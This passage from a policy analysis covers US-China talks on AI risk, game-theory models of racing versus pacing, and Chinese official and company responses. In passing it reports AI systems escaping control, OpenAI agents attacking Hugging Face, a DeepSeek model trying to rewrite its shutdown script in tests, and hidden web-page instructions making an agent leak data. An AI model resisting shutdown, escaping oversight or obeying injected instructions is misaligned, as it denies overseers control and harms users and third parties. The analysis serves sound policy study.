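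China's government has extensive power over technology companies but divides responsibility for AI among several bodies, including the cyberspace regulator, the industry ministry, the state planning commission and the science ministry. Lee and Hedlin point out that some of these agencies lack technical expertise. Many of the best experts work at private research institutes, which cannot demand a company's most advanced model or inspect its internal logs. A Chinese official who receives an American warning may therefore need help from experts who have no right to see the evidence.

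The American government is short of expertise too. Its main AI testing center has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for the British institute. Yet American developers released 59 notable models in the previous year, while British developers released one.

The fourth step needs a definition of "incident" and a designated contact on each side. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times whether an incident would be a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and "who sits at each end". A narrow definition, such as an AI system acting outside its developer's control and affecting the other country, would lead to few calls and make each one worth taking seriously. A broad definition that included ordinary hacking would also cover the espionage that each government routinely denies. Since American officials blame Chinese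 models for cyberattacks, the channel could easily become another place to exchange accusations.

Treasury officials and a vice premier can arrange a dialogue, but they are the wrong people to explain an emergency, such as an AI agent copying itself through a power company's network. That requires technical staff who are on duty at all hours and have authority to speak for their government. Neither government has said publicly who those staff would be.

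Lee and Hedlin think each country should first improve its own oversight of AI, which it could do without waiting for the other. They want the US to make testing of frontier models mandatory and to give outside auditors a duty to report. To keep the auditors independent, an industry association or government agency would choose and pay them. In China, they suggest that the cyberspace regulator define what companies must report while technical bodies develop the tests.

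No channel can guarantee the fifth step. The Center for American Progress acknowledges that the two countries have a mixed record of using their existing hotlines. But if they regularly used a channel for minor incidents, each side could check the other's reports against what it already knew, and would have that record to draw on in a serious case. The US government would also learn more about its own companies through the same duty to report incidents, which would be useful even if Beijing never answered.

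### Why the administration rejects a slowdown

VOA reports that at the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and called AI "almost completely good", though he also said that people had to be careful with its "bad elements". After the summit, according to Frudd, he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

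On September 8, Bessent gave the administration's most direct answer to calls for a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His reasoning also applies to any slowdown that would use up the American lead, which is the same limit Amodei describes. According to the Center for American Progress, Chinese cooperation might change Bessent's mind, or he might oppose a pause in any case and be using China as the reason. Asking Beijing directly would help settle which is true, but the published results of the summits don't indicate that anyone has.

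Bessent's other reason is defense. He told CNBC that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that the best protection is for American laboratories to "continue at the frontier". This argument has some merit. AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, and defenders can use that time to find and repair flaws before attackers get similar tools. If the United States slowed down alone, that head start would shrink.

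But if both countries slowed equally, defenders would keep their head start and have more time to make repairs. Bessent also goes too far in blaming Chinese models for every attack, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Faster American AI development provides better defenses, but it also produces systems like those that escaped in July.

A binding limit would also have an economic cost. Investors have put enormous sums into AI because they expect rapid progress, and a limit would disappoint many of them, though Trump's "trillions of dollars" is not a calculation. An elected president has good reason to want strong evidence of danger before accepting that cost. The people asking him to accept it also disagree about how much time they need.

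The administration has been more willing to restrain companies than its speeches suggest. The Center for American Progress describes a secret system that amounts to licensing frontier models. The government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The system exempts Chinese open-weight models, so they face fewer restrictions in the United States than American models do.

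These measures delay release without slowing development, and the military understanding does not slow development either. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition" because each country could keep racing while people stayed involved in military decisions. A limit on the speed of development would restrict that competition, so an administration that agrees to guardrails because they leave the race alone has not moved closer to slowing it.

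Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to approve talks, but considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". That confidence could in principle also support a slowdown, since a country that is ahead "by a lot", as Trump puts it, can give up some of its lead. So far the administration has instead concluded that it must protect the lead because it is so valuable.

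### The Senate and the new Congress

A treaty to slow AI would need the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 votes if all 100 take part. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January, but a treaty would still need Republican votes. It would also need Trump's support, because the Senate cannot negotiate or ratify a treaty without the president.

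The September commitments needed no Senate vote, and a president can make many other agreements with foreign governments on his own authority. Congress can also approve an international agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did with the 1972 US-Soviet interim agreement on missiles. But a president's promise alone is a weak basis for slowing companies for several years, because the next president could withdraw it and companies could challenge in court any restriction without clear legal authority.

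VOA reported that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative in the incoming majority, called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban artificial superintelligence, and said this could not wait until 2027. This is one member's position, not a party program. A bill of that kind would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

A law requiring companies to report incidents would have better prospects than a pause. It would fit Trump's call for moderate safety rules, cost companies little and supply the information that the channel lacks. But domestic politics may lead Trump to focus on other subjects. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that progress was easier on farm trade than on AI (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Farm trade could also help Trump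 in agricultural states after the Republicans' midterm losses.

### What unofficial dialogues have produced

While official talks lapsed, experts kept meeting. Since 2019, Brookings and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together American and Chinese specialists on AI and national security. Diplomats call such meetings Track II because the participants do not represent their governments, which lets them discuss ideas without committing anyone. MacCarthy and Schonander credit these meetings with helping to prepare the Geneva talks. They also mention a 2026 Brookings report on a common understanding of AI risks from non-state actors.

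That was the subject Bessent chose in May, and other ideas from experts have since appeared in official policy. Before the Beijing summit, Chan recommended official communication channels, nonbinding safety guidelines and limited sharing of information about misuse and incidents. The governments have now agreed to the channels and to a means of sharing that information. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted the countries to compare methods of red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Bessent's plan to exchange best practices for testing is similar.

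The similarities do not prove that the experts persuaded anyone. Mythos and the summer's incidents gave officials strong reasons of their own to act, and two years of continued expert meetings had not revived the Geneva talks. The meetings seem most useful for having proposals ready when governments become interested. Experts could now use the meetings to draft a definition of an incident, which would be less awkward for them than for officials who must answer accusations.

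### Before Miami

The Miami meeting will take place during the G20 summit. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump told Fox News Xi would attend. Much of the presidents' unfinished business is about trade. They still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what happens when their trade truce expires on January 10.

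Relations have become tenser in the meantime. In early December, Washington warned American companies that they could have their assets seized under new Chinese regulations if they complied with US sanctions or export controls. China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of double standards, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). The two countries are also still arguing over supplies of rare earths, metals needed for many electronic products.

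The most useful step on AI that the presidents could realistically take in Miami would be to name the offices at each end of the channel and define what they must report. This would reduce the risk of misunderstanding but would not add time for pacing frontier AI. Nothing agreed so far requires Chinese developers to slow down.

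## When each side would prefer to slow down

Bessent says the United States can't pause because China won't. Whether China would keep racing against a slower United States depends on how much each government expects to gain from racing and how much it fears a catastrophe. An example with invented numbers shows how much the answer can vary.

### Three versions of one choice

Two countries each choose to pace or to race. Each would lose 100 in an AI catastrophe, whichever country caused it. The probability of a catastrophe is 5% if both pace, 25% if one races and 30% if both race. A country that races alone also gains an advantage worth W, and the other loses W. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of the real risk.

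If both countries pace, each expects to lose 5, which is 5% of 100. If both race, each expects to lose 30. If only one races, it gets W − 25 and the other gets −W − 25. The table shows one country's expected payoff for three values of W.

| What the countries do | W = 25 | W = 10 | W = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both pace | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| It races, the other paces | 0 | −15 | −22 |
| It paces, the other races | −50 | −35 | −28 |
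| Both race | −30 | −30 | −30 |

When W is 25, racing is better whatever the other country does. It gives 0 instead of −5 if the other country paces, and −30 instead of −50 if it races. Both countries therefore race and get −30, although both would prefer the −5 they would get if both paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios has also used for the AI companies' situation.

When W is 10, each country prefers to do what the other does. Racing against a country that paces gives −15, which is worse than the −5 from pacing, but pacing against a country that races is worse than racing too. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt. When W is 3, pacing is better whatever the other country does. Even if the other races, racing too would add 5 to a country's expected loss from catastrophe and avoid a loss of only 3. With these probabilities, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma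 when W is above 20, and pacing is always better when W is below 5.

Verification alone is enough in the assurance game, because neither country wants to cheat a partner that is pacing. Each needs only enough confidence that the other is pacing too. When W is 10, a country does better by pacing if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to pace. When W is 19, that threshold rises to about 93%.

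Even with perfect verification, each country in the prisoner's dilemma could gain 5 by racing while the other paced. An agreement would also need enforcement or a change in the payoffs. A penalty of more than 5 would stop a country from racing against a partner that paced. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to be more than 10.

The simplest penalty is to start racing again. A cheater would gain 5 once and then get −30 instead of −5 in every later round. But the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) points out that this threat fails if both countries know which round will be the last. Neither can punish cheating in the last round, so both race in it. Because they will race in that round anyway, the threat of racing can't deter cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning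 applies to every earlier round. The threat also weakens if artificial general intelligence (AGI) could arrive soon and end the game before the punishment had much effect.

The example leaves out what a country loses by slowing down. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, so this loss could be large. If pacing lowered each country's payoff by 12, the assurance game at W = 10 would become a prisoner's dilemma.

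### Which version fits AI

Abraham and colleagues give a condition for two evenly matched countries to be in a prisoner's dilemma:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

A is the value of developing AGI first, B is the value of coming second, and c is the cost to both countries if either accelerates. A cautious country has a chance x of beating one that accelerates. Two countries going equally fast have even chances, so accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first by 0.5 − x. If c is larger than (0.5 − x)(A − B), the expected gain from accelerating alone, the countries are in an assurance game, where each prefers to pace if the other does. Whatever these values are, neither country would pace alone, because both bear the full cost if even one accelerates.

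*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, assumes that there is no risk if neither country builds superintelligence. The assurance game then begins when the probability of losing control exceeds this threshold:

value of winning / (value of winning + cost of catastrophe)

For a leader who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, the low end of Amodei's range for a civilizational catastrophe. For a leader who thinks catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. A commenter objected that some leaders might value winning very highly because they hoped AI would save them from aging.

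*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also treats the race as an assurance game, or "trust dilemma". It argues that anyone who expects superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage should, for the same reason, expect a race for it to be extremely dangerous. This is a good argument against assuming a prisoner's dilemma, but it can't establish which game the two governments are in. That depends on how their leaders weigh victory against catastrophe, which nobody has measured.

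### What the models add about leads and secrecy

The oldest of these models comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. If every team knows the others' abilities, the leader takes just enough precautions to stay ahead:

leader's safety = lead / enmity

Safety is the probability of avoiding disaster. Enmity runs from 0, for a team that doesn't mind who wins, to 1, for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster, and half that lead means 65%. Halving the enmity as well would bring the risk back to 30%.

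A newer model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, lets catastrophe be worse than defeat. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that each of two states either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, with no risk. Four parameters determine what they do:

- **Capability gap:** how far the leader is ahead, starting from 0.
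- **Winner's advantage:** how much worse it is to lose safely than to win safely, from 0 to 1.
- **Cost of uncontrolled superintelligence:** measured against a safe win, which is worth 1.
- **Technological uncertainty:** how far the outcome depends on things other than the gap.

Different values of these parameters lead to four possible "worlds":

| World | Stable outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Safe Harmony | Both states pause |
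| Preemption | Both states race |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races |

The appendix gives formulas for the boundaries between these worlds. With the winner's advantage at its maximum of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1, two equal states both race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in the Trust world, and above 8.9 both pause. Lowering the winner's advantage to 0.7 moves the first boundary from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty has about the same effect, because racing becomes a less reliable way to win.

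A "pause" in this model is closer to pacing, since one state still wins even if both pause. The 15% is an assumption that Roussel and colleagues chose after looking at surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. They argue that fear of losing control is rising, but their evidence is mostly expert letters, American opinion polls, and government measures from 2023 and 2024, from which we can learn little about Trump or Xi.

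In both models, each side chooses only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, instead let two firms change speed at any time while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. The firms race if the danger is low and pace if it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can last, and the threat of a renewed race can keep the firms pacing. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

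Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that limit AI development to the speed of safety research give up less progress. If the danger stays constant once AI passes the safety threshold, raising the speed of safety research from 50% to 90% of full development speed reduces the danger needed to sustain pacing by four-fifths.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Suppose pacing means working at half speed and a firm can hide its progress for two months. If it raced in secret, it would gain a one-month lead before its rival could respond. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing breaks down if firms can hide their progress for too long. Fudenberg and Koh therefore think embedded evaluators, the first step in Amodei's plan, could be useful.

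Armstrong and colleagues found that information can raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, an enmity of 1, and differences in ability that can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution, the risk is zero if neither team knows either team's ability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. But these teams can't make agreements or respond to each other, so they learn only how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh's model is a better guide to an agreement, in which each country can see cheating and react to it.

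Even good monitoring may not be enough without trust. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but considered an enforceable agreement very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and models firms that can't restart once they stop. In the model, if each firm thinks its rival is too likely to be a type that never stops, both race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster monitoring can at first make an early stop less likely, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

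### Whether a close race favors a truce

Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that the closer the race, the stronger the case for a truce. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent starts ten miles away, should run. But if both start level, each has a serious chance of dying, and they would do better to cancel the race.

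A race could also have "momentum", meaning that each further step ahead is worth more than the last. A country far ahead would then have good reason to push on. But two countries that were level would gain little from their first steps, and each could match the other's investment.

This explains why equally matched countries might want a truce, but not why they would keep it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argued in 2024 that arms control would be extremely unstable in a tight race because either side could break out too easily. Runners can see when a rival starts to run, but a government may not detect a rival's secret AI training. A country with a lead has some months to discover cheating before it falls behind, while a country without one falls behind immediately. Momentum makes this worse, because even a small secret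 lead could grow. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that each country would worry about secret racing, and they propose inspections in addition to their joint laboratory.

A large lead makes it safer for the leader to slow down, but it can also make the other country less willing to do so. The Leuven formulas illustrate this. Suppose catastrophe costs three times the value of a safe win, with the winner's advantage at 1 and uncertainty at 0.1 as before:

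| Capability gap | Laggard's chance of winning if both pause | Its chance if it races alone | Stable outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 82% | Both pause or both race |
| 0.2 | 12% | 38% | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 0.5 | 1% | 3% | Leader pauses, laggard races |

Equal states can agree to pause because each already has an even chance of winning safely. At a gap of 0.2, the laggard has so little to lose by abandoning the pause that it accepts the extra risk. At 0.5, it still prefers to race but is very unlikely to win. A moderate lead is therefore the worst case for the leader, because the laggard refuses to pause and is still close enough for its refusal to do harm. Nobody knows how to convert a seven-month lead into a gap on this scale, so the model can't show whether the United States is in that position.

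The New Indian Express places Amodei's first essay in the Subversion world because he expects China to keep racing and wants export controls to limit what it can achieve. The newspaper objects that Subversion ends when the laggard comes to fear catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. The objection is right about what the laggard wants, but Amodei might still favor export controls because, as the table shows, a wider gap makes the laggard much less likely to succeed by racing.

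Fudenberg and Koh describe another way to reach a truce. In the pacing equilibrium they construct, the follower races until it catches up, and then both firms pace together. The leader accepts losing its lead only if it expects the follower to slow down at that point and would not lose too much by waiting. If China insisted on equality before slowing, the United States would have to give up the lead that Amodei wants to protect.

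### What could change the payoffs

A serious accident could make both governments more afraid of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face had some of this effect inside OpenAI. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and the company paused training its models. He later said that the world might need to pace AI development so that society could prepare.

In the example, suppose an accident convinced both governments that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 150 instead of 100. At W = 25, the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game. But each country would pace only if it were at least 78% sure that the other would too, so they would still need good verification. If only the United States changed its estimate, both would continue to race, because China would still prefer to race whatever the United States did, and the United States would rather race than be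 left behind. An accident in one country is therefore much more useful if the other government believes the evidence, and it is uncertain how Beijing would interpret an American report.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that such warnings can't stop a race by themselves. A catastrophe hurts both sides equally whoever deploys the technology first, so the harm cancels out when a country decides whether to move before its rival. Similarly, a country in the example that is sure the other will race faces a 25% risk even if it paces, so it can avoid only the extra five percentage points. A warning is more useful when countries have a realistic chance of slowing together. The paper recommends making developers liable for harm and sharing the winner's gains. In the example, a rule that made a lone racer hand over 8 of its gains would reduce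 W from 25 to 17 and create an assurance game.

People may also respond less to danger than these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, riskier kind. A player who always chose the risky option faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback after winning or tying. Players took risks about as often at 60% as at 90%. They took more risks after their opponent had taken one, and tended to take more when they fell behind. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, and the players were paid volunteers, so this is weak evidence of how governments would respond to the threat of a shared catastrophe. But it gives some reason to doubt that a higher estimate of the danger would be enough to slow a country that thinks it is losing.

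Even without an accident, evidence of misalignment could change the payoffs by raising the estimated probability of catastrophe. It could also reduce W, because a country gains little from an AI it can't control. But good news about safety could weaken an agreement. If safety research cut the risk of catastrophe to 12% with one racer and 15% with two, while the risk under joint pacing stayed at 5%, the assurance game at W = 10 would become a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh find, however, that faster safety research favors pacing because it lets firms that pace move faster too. An agreement might therefore last longer if it allowed more development as safety improved.

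What leaders say can change W. Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" and Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China led both imply a very large W. If officials in both countries came to believe them, W could rise from 10 to 25, and an agreement that had needed only verification would then also need enforcement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how this thinking has taken hold in the United States, where a congressional commission called in 2024 for a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

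The winner may gain less than this. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. Others think spies would soon erase any advantage. American leaders could also lower the stakes by promising to share the benefits of advanced AI, or discourage racing with trade threats. But Beijing would have little reason to believe a promise to share while the president was saying the winner takes everything.

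## How China's government, companies and experts see the proposal

Beijing has another reason for distrust, which is that Amodei asked for China's cooperation in the same essay in which he asked Washington to keep advanced chips away from Chinese companies. Chinese officials and state media responded mostly to the request about chips. They criticized his motives at length but said little about whether AI development should slow down.

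### A safety appeal with containment attached

Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied on September 14, two days after the essay appeared. He said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). His answer the next day was milder. He called for safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control, but said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He named the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI.

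Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed in The Indian Express's *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, points out that the first reply was about Amodei's framing and took no position on any particular way of pacing frontier AI. The second reply took no position on this either. The ministry has therefore rejected the idea of a Chinese threat without ruling out a slowdown.

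The state-run Global Times was harsher. Its editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, as KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports. According to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026), the editors objected particularly to the order of Amodei's steps, in which the United States would first "strangle" Chinese development and then negotiate. The measures they listed were a ban on selling chips and chipmaking machines to China, action against distillation, and better protection of model weights from theft.

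Amodei does ask for all three. But the third is hardly hostile, since Chinese officials have discussed making theft of their own companies' AI a national security offense, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*. The Global Times also argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI worldwide, as NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reports. This could be true if Chinese companies lost access to safety research, but a ban on selling chips doesn't block access to published papers.

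Others focused on Anthropic's interests. Stan reports that Xiao Qian, who studies AI governance at Tsinghua University, pointed out that the company competes with Chinese open models. The newspaper China Daily called the proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Anthropic would benefit from restrictions on its rivals, which is a good reason to check its claims but does not make them false. Zhang (2026) explains in ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* that political analysts in Beijing study balance sheets and polls to understand American leaders, and therefore often miss how sincerely those leaders hold their beliefs.

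China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI risks the day after Amodei's. He probably wrote it before Amodei's appeared, so it is better evidence of his priorities than of his reaction to pacing. The American think tank SCSP (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that Chen listed six kinds of risk, beginning with political security. He warned that a convincing fake recording of a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. He also wrote that models from companies like Anthropic and OpenAI could find software flaws on a large scale, which put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He called for stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring of risks, and more technology made in China, but did not propose slowing AI development.

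Some Chinese engineers are distrustful too. In a blog post on September 13, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that within six months to a year AI would probably match him at his specialty, writing the low-level programs that make models run fast. He keeps working because other companies would develop the same abilities if he stopped. American companies give the same reason for not slowing down alone. But Liu does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI cheaply and openly, and he compared Anthropic's controlling it to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. The post is only one engineer's view, but Zhang found overwhelming support for it on the sites where Chinese technologists gather, and sympathetic coverage in state-owned media. Engineers who consider safety a pretext would have little enthusiasm for carrying out a pacing agreement.

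### Why a slowdown seems less urgent in Beijing

In *China is scared of AI*, Kyle Chan (2026) thinks American safety experts too often assume that China shares their worries. Chinese political leaders and company founders rarely describe AI as a threat to humanity's existence, mainly, Chan thinks, because they view recursive self-improvement differently. American companies are concentrating on it and think AI progress could soon take off. Chinese companies are working on it too, but they are short of compute and progress more slowly, so they think a takeoff is still far away. Chinese policymakers seem to agree, and Chan asks why they would slow down for a crisis they don't expect soon.

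According to *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, a major Chinese state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that people could lose control of artificial general intelligence. But it ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it thought loss of control was unlikely in the near term.

Most Chinese rules deal with more immediate political and social problems. Companies must register most new public-facing models and put them through many tests. They must also label AI-generated content and limit how humanlike their chatbots are. In one three-month period, the authorities removed nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content that they considered illegal or harmful, according to Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025). Breaking these rules can put a company's business at risk, so managers tend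 to worry about them more than about a distant catastrophe.

SCSP describes the main Chinese debate as control versus speed, where speed means how quickly people adopt AI as well as how quickly models improve. The government's "AI+" program aims for adoption of AI agents and new smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China could pursue these targets with models it already has, so they are less of an obstacle to pacing than they might seem.

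The two governments could misunderstand each other about the word "safety". The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and it can cover the security of Communist Party rule. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports talks on catastrophic risks but warns that parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. If an agreement simply required "safe" AI, one government could take that to mean censorship and the other protection from runaway systems. Negotiators could avoid this by naming specific dangers, such as a model escaping its test environment.

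Chan's account explains why Chinese companies feel little urgency, but it is only a weak reason for Beijing to ignore the danger. A takeoff at an American company could harm China even if Chinese companies were years away from their own, and so could another escape like the one in July.

### Signs of growing concern

Chinese leaders have begun to talk about this danger. Premier Li Qiang warned in June that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments delayed regulation, according to OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). In July, Xi said the world must keep AI under human control. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) reports that he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint about American restrictions. Chan adds that a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China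 (CAC), the main regulator of the internet and AI, later warned of "extreme loss of control" and cited the American incidents.

Practical experience with AI agents probably contributed. Early in 2026, many Chinese users installed OpenClaw, a tool that lets AI carry out tasks on a computer. In March, the national cybersecurity response team, CNCERT, warned that instructions hidden in web pages could make OpenClaw leak data. The Ministry of State Security then published guidance called the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which drew more than a million views on one social network, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

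The standards committee TC260, which works under the CAC, then wrote a 90-page report on agents and proposed eight new standards. The report dealt mainly with data leaks, unauthorized actions and failures that spread from one system to another, but it also included measures for limiting an agent's autonomy and intervening in its work, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. TC260 published a guide to using agents securely in July and a draft guide to developing them in September, neither of which is a mandatory standard.

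TC260's general safety framework shows a similar change. The second version, from 2025, was not binding, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered it a useful guide to Chinese thinking and possibly to future regulation. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote in a commentary on the CAC's website that the framework's aims included protecting humanity's long-term survival.

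TC260 released the third version on September 14, the same day that Guo complained of fear-mongering. It lists recursive self-improvement, models that deceive evaluators and models that break out of test environments, all of which concern Amodei. It also asks developers to check safety during training. Like the second version, it is guidance, and Zhao notes that it does not give outside evaluators a right to continuing access. The CAC appears to prefer guidance for now. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the regulator has not rushed to make new binding rules and keeps its influence through TC260's regular updates.

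Chinese scientists had been raising these concerns for years. Some signed a 2023 international statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. About 40 Chinese and foreign experts contributed to a more recent report led by Zeng Yi, a Chinese AI researcher, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. A Concordia AI researcher also worked on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) alongside Western scientists. These projects show that experts in the two countries can agree on the dangers. But SCSP thinks the Chinese specialists in such risks have much less authority than security and industry officials, so their signatures are weak evidence of what the government would accept.

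Chinese research on AI safety is growing much faster than the practice of testing products and publishing the results. Concordia AI's annual survey found that monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% from June 2025 to April 2026. But only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results with any release in the past year. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for only 3.6% of them, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. The two findings are compatible because Concordia counts a company as reporting if it publishes results for just one of its models.

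### Limits on releasing models

Chinese companies have started to restrict their most capable models, though for different reasons. In the summer of 2026, the Commerce Ministry led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) about limiting foreign access to advanced models, including open-weight ones. The Straits Times describes this mainly as an effort to protect a national asset. Delo separately reports that officials from the CAC and the state planning commission visited Chinese laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. China had new export controls on AI by late October, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* concluded that they did not mean the end of open-weight models.

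DeepSeek published the most detailed company policy on December 3. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) and ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explain how it works:

1. DeepSeek assesses each model for four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control.
2. For each risk, it compares the model with the best open-weight model and the leading closed ones, then places it in one of three levels. The requirements get stricter as the model approaches the frontier.
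3. It tests models intended for download without the filters on its online service, because people who download the weights don't get those filters.
4. It approves online use and download separately. It can withhold the weights of a model at the frontier if it can't show a sufficient margin of safety.

Concordia AI had recently shown why the third step matters. In its test, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 12% of the time with the company's filters and 40% without them.

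The policy restricts release, not training, so DeepSeek could still build a dangerous model and use it internally. It also measures danger relative to other models. That is reasonable when an equally capable model is already free to download, since withholding another would achieve little. But if the frontier itself became very dangerous, a model somewhat behind it could also be dangerous yet face less strict requirements. If an American slowdown brought DeepSeek closer to the frontier, its own policy would make it harder for the company to release weights.

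Other companies have taken smaller steps. Alibaba and Tencent released models with reduced hacking abilities, and Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages. Zhipu is also working with Concordia AI on a scheme that would sort models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers would release green models fully, give vetted researchers access to yellow models first, and withhold red models until a review was complete.

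Beijing would lose influence abroad if it abandoned open weights altogether. Developers now build roughly 70% of the adapted models on Hugging Face from Chinese ones, according to Trivium. Trivium's Kendra Schaefer thinks a major security incident could turn the government against open weights. Judging by its handling of COVID-19, she expects it would stop releases without disclosing what had happened. Foreigners would then have fewer Chinese models to worry about but would know less about the work inside Chinese laboratories.

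### Who could commit China

All of China's ministries answer to the Party leadership, so Xi could commit the country to pacing more easily than an American president could commit the United States. Carrying out that commitment would involve many bodies with different aims. The last column in this table is an inference from their current powers.

| Body | Present role in AI | Possible role in a pacing agreement |
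| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberspace Administration | Regulates content and public AI services, and oversees TC260 and CNCERT | Inspect developers and enforce rules |
| Ministry of State Security | Handles intelligence and political security | Decide what foreigners may see |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Plans investment and the spread of AI | Limit spending on large data centers |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Promotes AI in industry | Set technical requirements |
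| Ministry of Science and Technology | Helps set rules for ethical review of research | Review dangerous research |
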